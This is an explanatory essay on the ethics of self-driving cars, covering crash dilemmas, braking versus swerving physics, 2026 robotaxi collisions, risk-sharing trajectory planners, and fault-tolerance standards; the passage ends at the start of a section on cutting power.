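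Templeton has a better argument, which doesn't depend on fleet size. Suppose there is one dilemma for every 1,000 road deaths, and driverless cars would halve the number of deaths. On the 2024 figures, replacing human drivers would save about 54 lives a day, and there would be about 39 dilemmas a year. If the ideal response to each dilemma saved one extra life, delaying the replacement by one day would lead to more deaths than a year of ideal responses would prevent.

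This is a strong reason not to keep the cars off the road until philosophers agree, but the question still matters because the cars will do something in those 39 cases. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests a simple answer in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). Designers could give weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, and accept that these will sometimes give a bad result.

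### What the car can know

In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that a car's perception is best represented as a range of possible worlds, each with a probability. Very few of those worlds have killing A and killing B as their only outcomes. Many of the others involve less harm, so the car should probably aim for whatever keeps it furthest from catastrophe.

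A car may not even detect the people it could hit. The engineer Philip Koopman reports in the same discussion that a commonly used vision system repeatedly failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing. A car can't take a road worker's life into account when choosing what to do if it hasn't detected the worker.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a car makes a sequence of decisions, revising each as new data arrives, instead of one decision with a known result. A system that learns from examples would also need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and somebody would have to specify the right response before it could learn from them.

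These points are strong arguments against any policy that relies on personal details. William Widen, a law professor in the discussion with Koopman and Kuipers, had seen a system at Georgia Tech that let its designers weight people differently. Koopman answered that if cars protected hospital staff, other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs.

But a car that is uncertain about what is around it still has to choose where to go. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a person and a 5 per cent chance that someone is on the verge, those estimates are relevant to the choice. Roff's point about training even gives people a reason to discuss dilemmas, since someone has to decide what counts as right. Roff quotes Patrick Lin's defence of the thought experiments, that they isolate questions such as whether numbers matter.

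### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) combines the limits of the car's information with the mechanics of driving. A properly serviced car is about to crash and will hit something, though not another vehicle on the road, whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. Davnall concludes that it should always brake in a straight line, whatever is in front of it.

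Davnall argues that philosophers can't first decide which outcome is better and leave the risks to engineers. When a city considers building a stadium, much of the moral question is how far it should go to protect the builders; it isn't choosing between a builder's life and an evening's entertainment. Likewise, a car's designers have to consider every risk of a manoeuvre, including losing control, and two options that looked equally bad may then turn out to be very different.

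Most of the danger comes from the car's speed. Davnall cites research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of death is more than twice as high in an impact at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and more than five times as high as at 30 km/h. The car should therefore slow down as much as it can before it hits anything.

Only the tyres can slow the car. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, and the greatest force it can transmit before it slides is called the limiting friction. Davnall explains that braking and steering share this force, so a car that swerves must either brake less and hit at a higher speed, or exceed the limiting friction and skid. A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid. It may also spin and hit something side-on, which is more dangerous for the people inside. In figures Davnall quotes, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph is 3 per cent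 in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in an impact on the driver's side.

Swerving might still be justified if the car could determine that the collision ahead would be far worse than the one to the side. Davnall doesn't think it could. A car's sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss people at the back. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve. To find out more about everyone nearby, cars would have to collect personal data constantly, which would violate people's privacy and create new security risks. Designers also have to pick the same policy for every car of a given model, and other road users already expect an emergency stop.

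### A simple model of braking and swerving

A rough calculation can test the claim about tyres. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road is 0.8, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. The greatest acceleration *a* that the tyres can produce in any direction is then 0.8 × 9.81, or 7.85 m/s².

The car needs *v*²/2*a*, or 12.3 metres, to stop from speed *v*. It needs √(2*d*/*a*) to move a distance *d* sideways using all its grip. For 2 metres this is 0.71 seconds, during which the car travels 9.9 metres forward and loses almost no speed. The car can therefore swerve past something 10 metres away that it would hit at about 22 km/h if it braked.

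Davnall is right by a wide margin when there are pedestrians both ahead and to the side. A car that swerves hits the pedestrian to the side at nearly 50 km/h, and by Rosén and Sander's figures, that person would be more than five times as likely to die as a pedestrian straight ahead. To minimise expected deaths, the car should swerve towards one person only if there were more than five people in front of it.

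The swerve also needs more room because the car has to straighten up afterwards. After 0.71 seconds the car is moving sideways at 5.6 metres per second, and straightening up takes another 0.71 seconds and another 2 metres of width. If the car has only 2 metres to spare, it must start steering back halfway through. The manoeuvre then takes 2√(*d*/*a*), or 1.01 seconds, and uses 14 metres of road, which is more than the car needs to stop.

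| Speed | Braking to a stop | Moving 2 m sideways | Moving 2 m sideways and straightening up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 5.9 m | 8.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.9 m | 14.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 49.2 m | 19.8 m | 28.0 m |

Whether braking or swerving takes less distance depends on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. Below about 40 km/h, braking takes less distance than swerving, with or without straightening up. Above about 57 km/h, swerving takes less distance than braking, even when it includes straightening up.

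Davnall claims that swerving around an object within the car's stopping distance is always wildly risky. The model doesn't support this at higher speeds. A car travelling at 100 km/h that detects a fallen load 45 metres ahead would hit it at about 29 km/h under full braking. It could instead move 2 metres sideways and straighten up using about 40 per cent of its grip.

Steering also leaves more grip for braking than it might seem. The two forces act at right angles, so a tyre that uses 60 per cent of its grip for steering still has 80 per cent available for braking. However, the model ignores the time it takes to turn the wheels and any patches of poor grip, both of which favour braking.

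Engineers are already trying to make cars swerve when they cannot stop in time. Van der Ploeg and colleagues designed an emergency steering system for cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a stationary object, too close for the car to stop. The software generates paths within the limits of the tyres' grip, rejects any that would leave the drivable space or hit another road user, and starts steering at the last moment when a swerve would still work. The team tested it in simulation and on the road. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen, 2023) simulates a car that is 26 metres behind a braking vehicle but would need 42.3 metres to brake safely. The car steers around the vehicle without a collision.

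### The premise that carries the conclusion

The physics shows that braking in a straight line gives the lowest impact speed. To conclude that it is also the least risky action, Davnall must also assume that the car can't establish that a path to the side is clear. In the main case this is true by definition, because both paths end in a collision. But Davnall also applies the conclusion to an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, where the only person in sight steps out in front of it. In that case, the argument against swerving depends on hazards the car can't rule out, such as a ditch hidden by the verge or a bump that would start a skid.

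That is plausible for a verge but much less so for an empty lane next to the car. The car's sensors monitor that lane anyway, and the two lanes probably have the same surface. Even Templeton, who wants engineers to leave dilemmas alone, thinks swerving into a clear lane makes sense. Davnall's conclusion is therefore most convincing for slow, crowded streets, where there is rarely a clear path, and least convincing for fast, open roads.

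Davnall's argument also doesn't apply to a car with failed brakes, since it assumes the car is properly serviced. A car without brakes can't make an emergency stop, and it has all its grip available for steering. Anyone who wants to dismiss that case has to rely on Templeton's argument that it will hardly ever happen.

Davnall is more tentative when other vehicles are involved. Suppose a tarpaulin blows into the road in front of a car that has a large truck close behind it. Braking gently and hitting the tarpaulin would give the better outcome. Davnall still sees substantial risks in letting every car of a model decide which objects are worth hitting, and suggests that always making an emergency stop may be good enough.

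That could be the right policy, but it is an ethical choice. It protects whatever is in front of the car but puts the passengers at some risk of being hit from behind. If six people are ahead and one is at the side, it also raises the expected number of deaths for the sake of predictability. Some of Davnall's reasons are explicitly moral or legal, including privacy, the equal right to life and the manufacturer's defence in court.

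### Collisions where the car could only slow down

Driverless cars do have collisions that they can't avoid once they have detected the danger. On 17 January 2026, a taxi run by the company Zoox hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it, possibly injuring the driver's hand. Zoox said its vehicle had tried to avoid the door but that "contact was unavoidable", according to Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*

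Six days later, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash from video. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five, walked to the front of that car and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, this was the second case in federal records of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child.

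In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. Braking was probably the best response once the car detected her. In the simple model, a car travelling at 17 mph needs 3.7 metres to stop and 5.4 metres to swerve by 2 metres, and a queue of cars stood on one side. None of the accounts suggests that the car had to choose between victims in either collision.

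Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Its statement attributed this figure to its "peer-reviewed model" but didn't include the calculation. Koopman connects the claim with a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo fitted this model to data on human drivers. No real driver matches it, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then takes the best result, whereas a person would have to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out. Waymo's benchmark therefore treats swerving as sometimes better than braking in a straight line.

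NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions, but Koopman objects that it measures only what a driver does once the child is visible, not whether the driver should already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, raised a similar question when it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

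The reported speeds suggest that driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (17² − 6²), which is more than the 225 (15²) needed to stop from 15 mph. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl.

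## Sharing risk before a crash becomes certain

The Waymo car's speed had already determined much of what could happen to the girl by the time the car detected her. Some researchers think the ethics of driving is mostly about everyday choices of speed, distance and lane position, and they treat the final second before a crash as an extreme case.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving left does the same to the car's own passengers, because the truck is so much heavier. Staying in the middle also divides the risk between the cyclist and the passengers, but in different proportions. Templeton's point that dilemmas hardly ever happen doesn't apply here, since cars pass cyclists every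 day.

### Estimating the risk to each person

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury).

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner around this definition. It works in four steps, which it repeats every tenth of a second:

1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each poses to each road user.
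2. It sorts the trajectories by validity. A trajectory is invalid if, for example, the car can't physically follow it or it exceeds a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best class available.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost.

For the probability, a neural network predicts where each other road user will go, as a spread of likely positions, and the planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps with the car. The severity depends mainly on Δv, how much a road user's speed changes in the collision. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, colliding at angle α:

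Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a cyclist who, with the bicycle, weighs 100 kg, and the car is 8 metres per second faster. The cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner converts this change into a severity H:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a serious injury or worse. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. A person's risk on a trajectory is the maximum value of probability times severity along that trajectory.

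The limit on acceptable risk can replace some specific driving rules. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no limit, the car overtook because following the scooter kept it well below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, even without a rule about overtaking. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner chooses among them based on risk alone, without weighing comfort or progress.

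### The four cost terms

The cost of a valid trajectory combines risk, comfort and progress. The risk part has four terms, where R_i is the risk to person i and n is the number of people:

| Term | Formula | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = ΣR_i / n | A lower average risk |
| Equality | J_E = the average of \|R_i − R_j\| over all pairs | Smaller gaps between people's risks |
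| Worst-off person | J_M = (highest H_i)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | A less severe worst injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σr_i·R_i, with r_i from 0 to just under 1 | Moving risk towards those responsible for it |

The third term goes further than Leben's maximin rule, which compares people's chances of survival, because it ignores how likely the collision is. For the fourth, a road user can acquire responsibility by breaking a traffic rule, by driving something heavy or by having had more room to avoid the collision, as the rear driver usually does in a rear-end crash. Geisslinger combines the terms like this:

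J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

The weights w set how much each term counts. Subtracting the last term makes the risk to a responsible person count for less, without making it count negatively. The 2022 version prints the total-risk term a second time in place of J_R, which would cancel the first. Even with that misprint corrected, it lacks the division by n, so with three people and r = 0.5 for one of them, the total-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the car for endangering that person.

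The equality term can also make a harmful choice score better. Suppose two people have risks of 0.02 and 0.06, and the car could raise the first to 0.04 without helping the second. The average risk would rise from 0.04 to 0.05, but the gap would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 simulations. With those weights, the formula counts the change as an improvement, because the sum of the average and the gap falls from 0.08 to 0.07 (before multiplying by the weight). The weights Geisslinger later took from a survey avoid the problem in this case. They are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off person.

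### A case where the terms disagree

Take the car between the truck and the cyclist again, ignoring the truck driver, who is in little danger. Passing slowly keeps the car beside both of them for longer, so a collision is more likely but less severe. The figures are invented and far higher than in real traffic:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Gap | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
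| Pass close to the cyclist | 0 | 10% × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Pass close to the truck | 12% × 0.5 = 0.06 | 5% × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Pass slowly in the middle | 20% × 0.2 = 0.04 | 25% × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

Total risk favours passing close to the cyclist, equality favours passing close to the truck, and the worst-off term favours passing slowly. With the survey weights and no responsibility, the result depends on γ, the exponent in the worst-off term. If γ is 10, the costs of these three options are 0.068, 0.066 and 0.044 respectively, and the car passes slowly. If γ is 20, they are 0.035, 0.033 and 0.044, and the car passes close to the truck.

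The value of γ determines who bears the risk here, and that value didn't come from the survey. Geisslinger describes γ as an empirical factor that brings the worst-off term into the same range as the others, which makes it sound like a technical adjustment.

Responsibility can change the car's path again. Suppose γ is 20 and the cyclist has drifted over a lane marking, for which the designers assign r = 0.5. The cost is now 0.024 for passing close to the cyclist and 0.028 for passing close to the truck, so the car moves back towards the cyclist.

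### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also ran three of the terms alone. These are the summed severities of all the collisions:

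| Planner | Car's own passengers | Everyone else | Of whom pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined terms | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

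Whether the planner considered risk at all mattered much more than how it shared the risk out. Even the selfish planner caused just over half as much harm as the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the combined one cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent and raised harm to the car's passengers by 6 per cent. It also raised harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23, which is easy to miss because the table groups these people with cyclists.

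The case for combining the terms is weaker. Minimising total risk alone did slightly less harm overall than the combination and protected vulnerable road users almost as well. Using the worst-off term alone did more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising total risk, perhaps because it doesn't account for how likely each collision is.

These differences may not be reliable. A single collision can score up to 1, so a total of 1.50 could come from a few crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Its effects remain untested.

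Limiting acceptable risk to one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter gave a total of 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that driving slowly or stopping can cause accidents when other road users don't react, so the higher total under the stricter limit may partly result from how the simulation works.

Geisslinger could hardly tell the selfish and combined planners' trajectories apart in any one scenario. The difference shows up only in the totals across scenarios, so a passenger or police officer watching a single trip would be unlikely to notice that a car was using the selfish planner.

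### Planning from every road user's perspective

A car's estimate of other people's risk can also be wrong if it uses only the car's own information. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. It may estimate a low risk because it planned the manoeuvre, but the other driver doesn't know the plan. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that minimising risk from the car's perspective may not minimise it from other people's, and may even increase it.

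Their planner balances staying on course against one of three measures of risk. The egoistic measure averages the risks that other road users pose to the car, as the car estimates them. The altruistic measure averages the risks that the car poses to them, taking into account their uncertainty about what it will do. The collective measure is the mean of the two. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or motorway driving. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic measure and three times with each of the others, at low, moderate and high uncertainty.

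Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. In one left turn, the car went ahead of an approaching vehicle under egoistic planning but waited under collective planning. Altruistic planning gave the worst overall result because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer.

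The hypothesis holds in these simulations, but the comparison somewhat favours the collective planner, because the researchers measured overall risk by the same collective cost this planner minimises. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other road users did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set their uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage.

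A car would need to estimate accurately how well other drivers can predict it. In the simulation, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the simulated drivers were fairly certain what it would do, but slowed down and merged behind the vehicles when the drivers were less certain. If a real car overestimated how predictable it was, it would take gaps that surprised other drivers.

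The Geisslinger planner estimates the severity of harm separately for each person, based on mass and protection, but it does not account for how uncertainty differs between road users' perspectives. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore overstate their objection when they say the planner accounts for none of the differences between these perspectives.

### Risk profiles and the ethics case

Both planners share out risk from moment to moment, but developers also share it out when they choose sensors, operating areas and a launch date. UK law requires them to reduce a system's overall risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) point out that several designs may meet this standard while balancing the individual risks differently. They call a way of balancing these risks a risk profile, and describe four.

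Fairness in improvement reduces every risk by a similar amount. Fairness in outcome reduces the greatest risks first, so that the remaining risks are similar. Suppose human drivers impose a risk of 8 units on pedestrians and 4 on vehicle occupants, and a developer can remove 6 units in all. Fairness in improvement would leave pedestrians with 5 and occupants with 1, while fairness in outcome would leave each group with 3. The total remaining risk is 6 either way, so a developer who reported only the total would hide how the risk was divided.

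A long-term benefit profile allows more risk now in return for less later. Someone might use it to defend putting driverless cars on the road before they are clearly safer than human drivers. Menon and Alexander would use this profile only to refine the others, because the developer may be unable to show that the short-term risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

In the fourth profile, external risk transfer, one system takes on more risk to reduce risk in a wider one. For example, a driverless car might pull onto a rough verge to let an ambulance through, which is slightly worse for its passengers and much better for the patient.

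In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander extend the list to ten profiles, including one that gives priority to a particular group such as children. They also develop their proposal for an "ethics case". Engineers already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. An ethics case would argue that a system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its setting, and would rest on five claims:

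1. The engineers followed a professional code of ethics.
2. The developer has specified the system's ethical principles, and they fit the law and norms of the place where it will operate.
3. Those principles carry through into the design, by way of a stated risk profile.
4. The system behaves as the principles require.
5. The developer has looked for conflicts between the behaviour and the principles and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

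The Geisslinger planner would not yet pass. The second claim fails because nobody has set the values of r for different kinds of responsibility, and there is little evidence for the fourth because the responsibility term has not been tested.

An ethics case can also be well argued but start from a bad principle. Menon and Alexander let developers state selfish motives, such as protecting their reputation, because they want those motives in the open. Their only limit on principles is that they must fit law and social norms. That limit can still exclude some principles. Geisslinger reports that EU rules from 2022 forbid fully automated vehicles from putting the lives of people inside above those of people outside.

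### Where the weights come from

Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey. Each of its nine questions described two options that gave two people different probabilities and severities of harm, and participants chose the option they found morally better. The survey didn't say who the people were, to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. After removing participants who answered too quickly, Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted the answers of each of the remaining 247 and averaged them.

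Some set of weights matched all nine answers for about 81 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent of sets of random answers. This suggests that the three terms reflect part of how people judge risk. But 80 per cent of the participants were men, most were German, and they disagreed widely about the weights. Geisslinger accepts that averaging their views produces a compromise, not a consensus.

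The questions also used large probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance of injury in the example shown to participants, while the average risk to the car in the simulations was about three in 100,000. People who care a lot about the worst-off person when an injury is likely may care less when it is that unlikely.

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The second objection doesn't rule out the approach, since the weights exist to settle conflicts. But it means that the moral judgement lies largely in the weights, and a survey of people's preferences can't show that those preferences are right.

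### Unequal estimates and missing consent

Geisslinger and colleagues left age and sex out of the severity estimate to avoid discrimination. But people with equal estimated risks can then face unequal actual risks. Goodall's crash figures imply that when the planner equalises the estimated risks of an old and a young person, the older one is in more danger.

The planner does use mass and protection, which raises a version of the helmet problem. If a car drives closer to a heavy vehicle because that vehicle's occupants would be less badly hurt, it exposes them to more risk for having chosen a safer vehicle. Menon and Alexander think developers have to justify such a choice explicitly, even when it lowers the total risk. The crash data can also introduce bias. Impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is always occupied, and Geisslinger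 had to correct for this.

Nobody has asked the people in the next lane whether they accept their share of the risk. Passengers can refuse to ride in a driverless car, but cyclists can't choose whether to be near one. Geisslinger points out that a planner can't seek consent ten times a second, and suggests that people could consent to its principles instead. Menon and Alexander argue that such consent requires disclosure, so a developer that puts passengers ahead of pedestrians must make that clear to both groups.

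It is reasonable to demand disclosure, but disclosure isn't consent, because a pedestrian who objects to the policy still has to cross the road. Pedestrians never consented to how human drivers distribute risk either. A more realistic test is whether the system leaves anyone worse off, which depends on what it is compared with. The combined planner reduced harm to every group compared with the planner that had no risk term, but it increased harm to its own passengers and to people in other vehicles compared with the selfish planner.

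Geisslinger reports a stricter test from the German ethics commission, which thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduced everyone's risk equally. This is close to fairness in improvement. Compared with the planner with no risk term, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 81 per cent and to its own passengers by 23 per cent, which is closer to fairness in outcome. That seems the better result, since pedestrians and cyclists are more easily hurt and endanger others less, but it doesn't meet the commission's condition as worded.

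### What the risk estimate leaves out

The planner's collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where the road users it has detected will go next. The planner omits the risk to an undetected pedestrian from every term it uses to rank trajectories and from the limit on acceptable risk, so it can treat a trajectory straight towards that person as valid and rank it best.

Missing information can also cause an autonomous car to assign responsibility wrongly. Geisslinger describes a driver who makes way for another vehicle that is outside the car's sensor range. The car can't detect the reason for the manoeuvre, so it may hold that driver responsible and give less weight to their safety.

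Even the predictions for detected road users can be poor. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as Geisslinger and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. They switched to a simpler model whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit. The Geisslinger planner also assumes that the car will follow the chosen trajectory exactly. If the brakes fail and nothing updates the planner's braking limits, it will keep choosing trajectories that the car can no longer follow.

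## How much control a failed system should keep

Even if the planner registers that the brakes have failed, the car's makers must decide how much the planner may still do. If the car shuts its driving software down at the first fault, it can't steer around the people in front of it, but if the software stays in charge, it may act on the error that caused the failure.

Residual control means the abilities a system keeps after a fault or crash, and its authority to use them. A system can keep one without the other. A drone with a dead motor may still have full authority to fly but too little thrust to stay level. An aircraft function with a working motor and a false sensor reading can still act, but should no longer have the authority to. Removing authority protects people from the system's mistakes, but also stops the system from protecting them from other dangers.

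### Degrees of failure

Engineers have terms for how much of a system keeps working after a fault, but they use them inconsistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that some publications call a system fail-operational if it carries on as before, while others use the term if just enough of it keeps working to reach a defined state. They instead classify systems by whether, after a fault, they remain in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk), whether they still do their job, and how well.

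| After the fault, the system is | Safe state | Does its job |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at least as well as a fault-free system is expected to |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, but less well |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, it stops and moves to a defined condition |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Makes no difference |

Their example is a car with electronic steering in which two motors share the work. Suppose the steering needs 10 units of torque and motor A switches itself off after a fault. Motor A is then fail-safe. If motor B can supply all 10 units, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only 6, and 6 is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If 6 is too little, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A switched off as designed. Switching off motor A is therefore safe only if motor B keeps enough control of the steering.

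Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. A system with 20 possible faults has more than a million combinations, and the common assumption that only one fault occurs at a time covers 20 of them. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single combination the designers didn't cover invalidates a label for the whole system. They also doubt whether engineers can always divide the faults of a real, complex system into separate items. A claim that a car is "fail-operational" therefore means little without a list of the faults it covers.

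### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to. At level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, within its operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limit on where the system can drive. The car may stop in its current path, outside the traffic lanes or back at a depot.

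The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the definition requires only a reduced risk, and a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway can meet it. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is not always a safe state. They report that two documents from ISO, the international standards body, differ on this point.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft amendment from the UN commission behind the new driverless-car rules, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". According to a proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

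Manufacturers therefore have a lot of discretion. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests. That makes reporting important, but SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, noted a gap in the reporting rules. The text didn't require a report when a vehicle reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other road users on the way. A regulator who received only the required reports could miss cars that consistently stop in unsafe places.

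### Attainable and expected stops

Bryant Walker Smith, in an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016's definition makes the standard depend on the car's own design, even when that design is bad. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the car can manage after a fault, any car that can stop at all always achieves it. Smith proposes two terms instead. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

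Smith gives three cases:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane with its flashers on and calling for help is both the attainable and the expected stop.
- A blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Stopping in the lane is again both attainable and expected.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, so the car can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain. The expected stop is on the shoulder, because the vehicle and the road would have allowed it.

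In the deer case, the driving system has failed, though Smith adds that the failure doesn't necessarily deserve condemnation. A human driver blinded by a deer strike might also stop in the lane, but engineers can't redesign a human as they can a driving system.

The distinction is useful because it separates what a damaged car should do now from how people should judge its design afterwards. A maker can't lower the standard by fitting an inadequate backup battery. Smith admits that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

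The distinction could also create a bad incentive. If a stop in the lane counts as a failure and a lucky drive to the shoulder counts as a success, a maker has a reason to program a car with impaired sensors to try to reach the shoulder. Smith clearly doesn't want this, and writes that the system should still attempt to reduce risk. But anyone who scores these stops should count the danger of getting there as well as where the car ends up.

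Smith also called for a hierarchy of stopping places, from an active lane to a wide shoulder to the front of a hospital emergency department. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), an industry taxonomy, now provides common terms for such stops.

### Four designs for the moment after a fault

A system can be designed to lose power, stop where it is, finish a limited manoeuvre or hand control to a person when it can't continue its task. Each design relies on different things still working and puts different people at risk.

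| Design | What it assumes | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | The cut-off works and the system is less dangerous without power | People below it or in its path |
| Stop in place | The brakes work and the place is tolerable | Passengers, following traffic and anyone who needs the road |
| Finish a limited manoeuvre | The system can still steer, brake and detect people nearby | People beside the vehicle or along its new path |
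| Hand over | A person has enough time, information and working controls | Everyone nearby until that person is in control |

#### Cutting power

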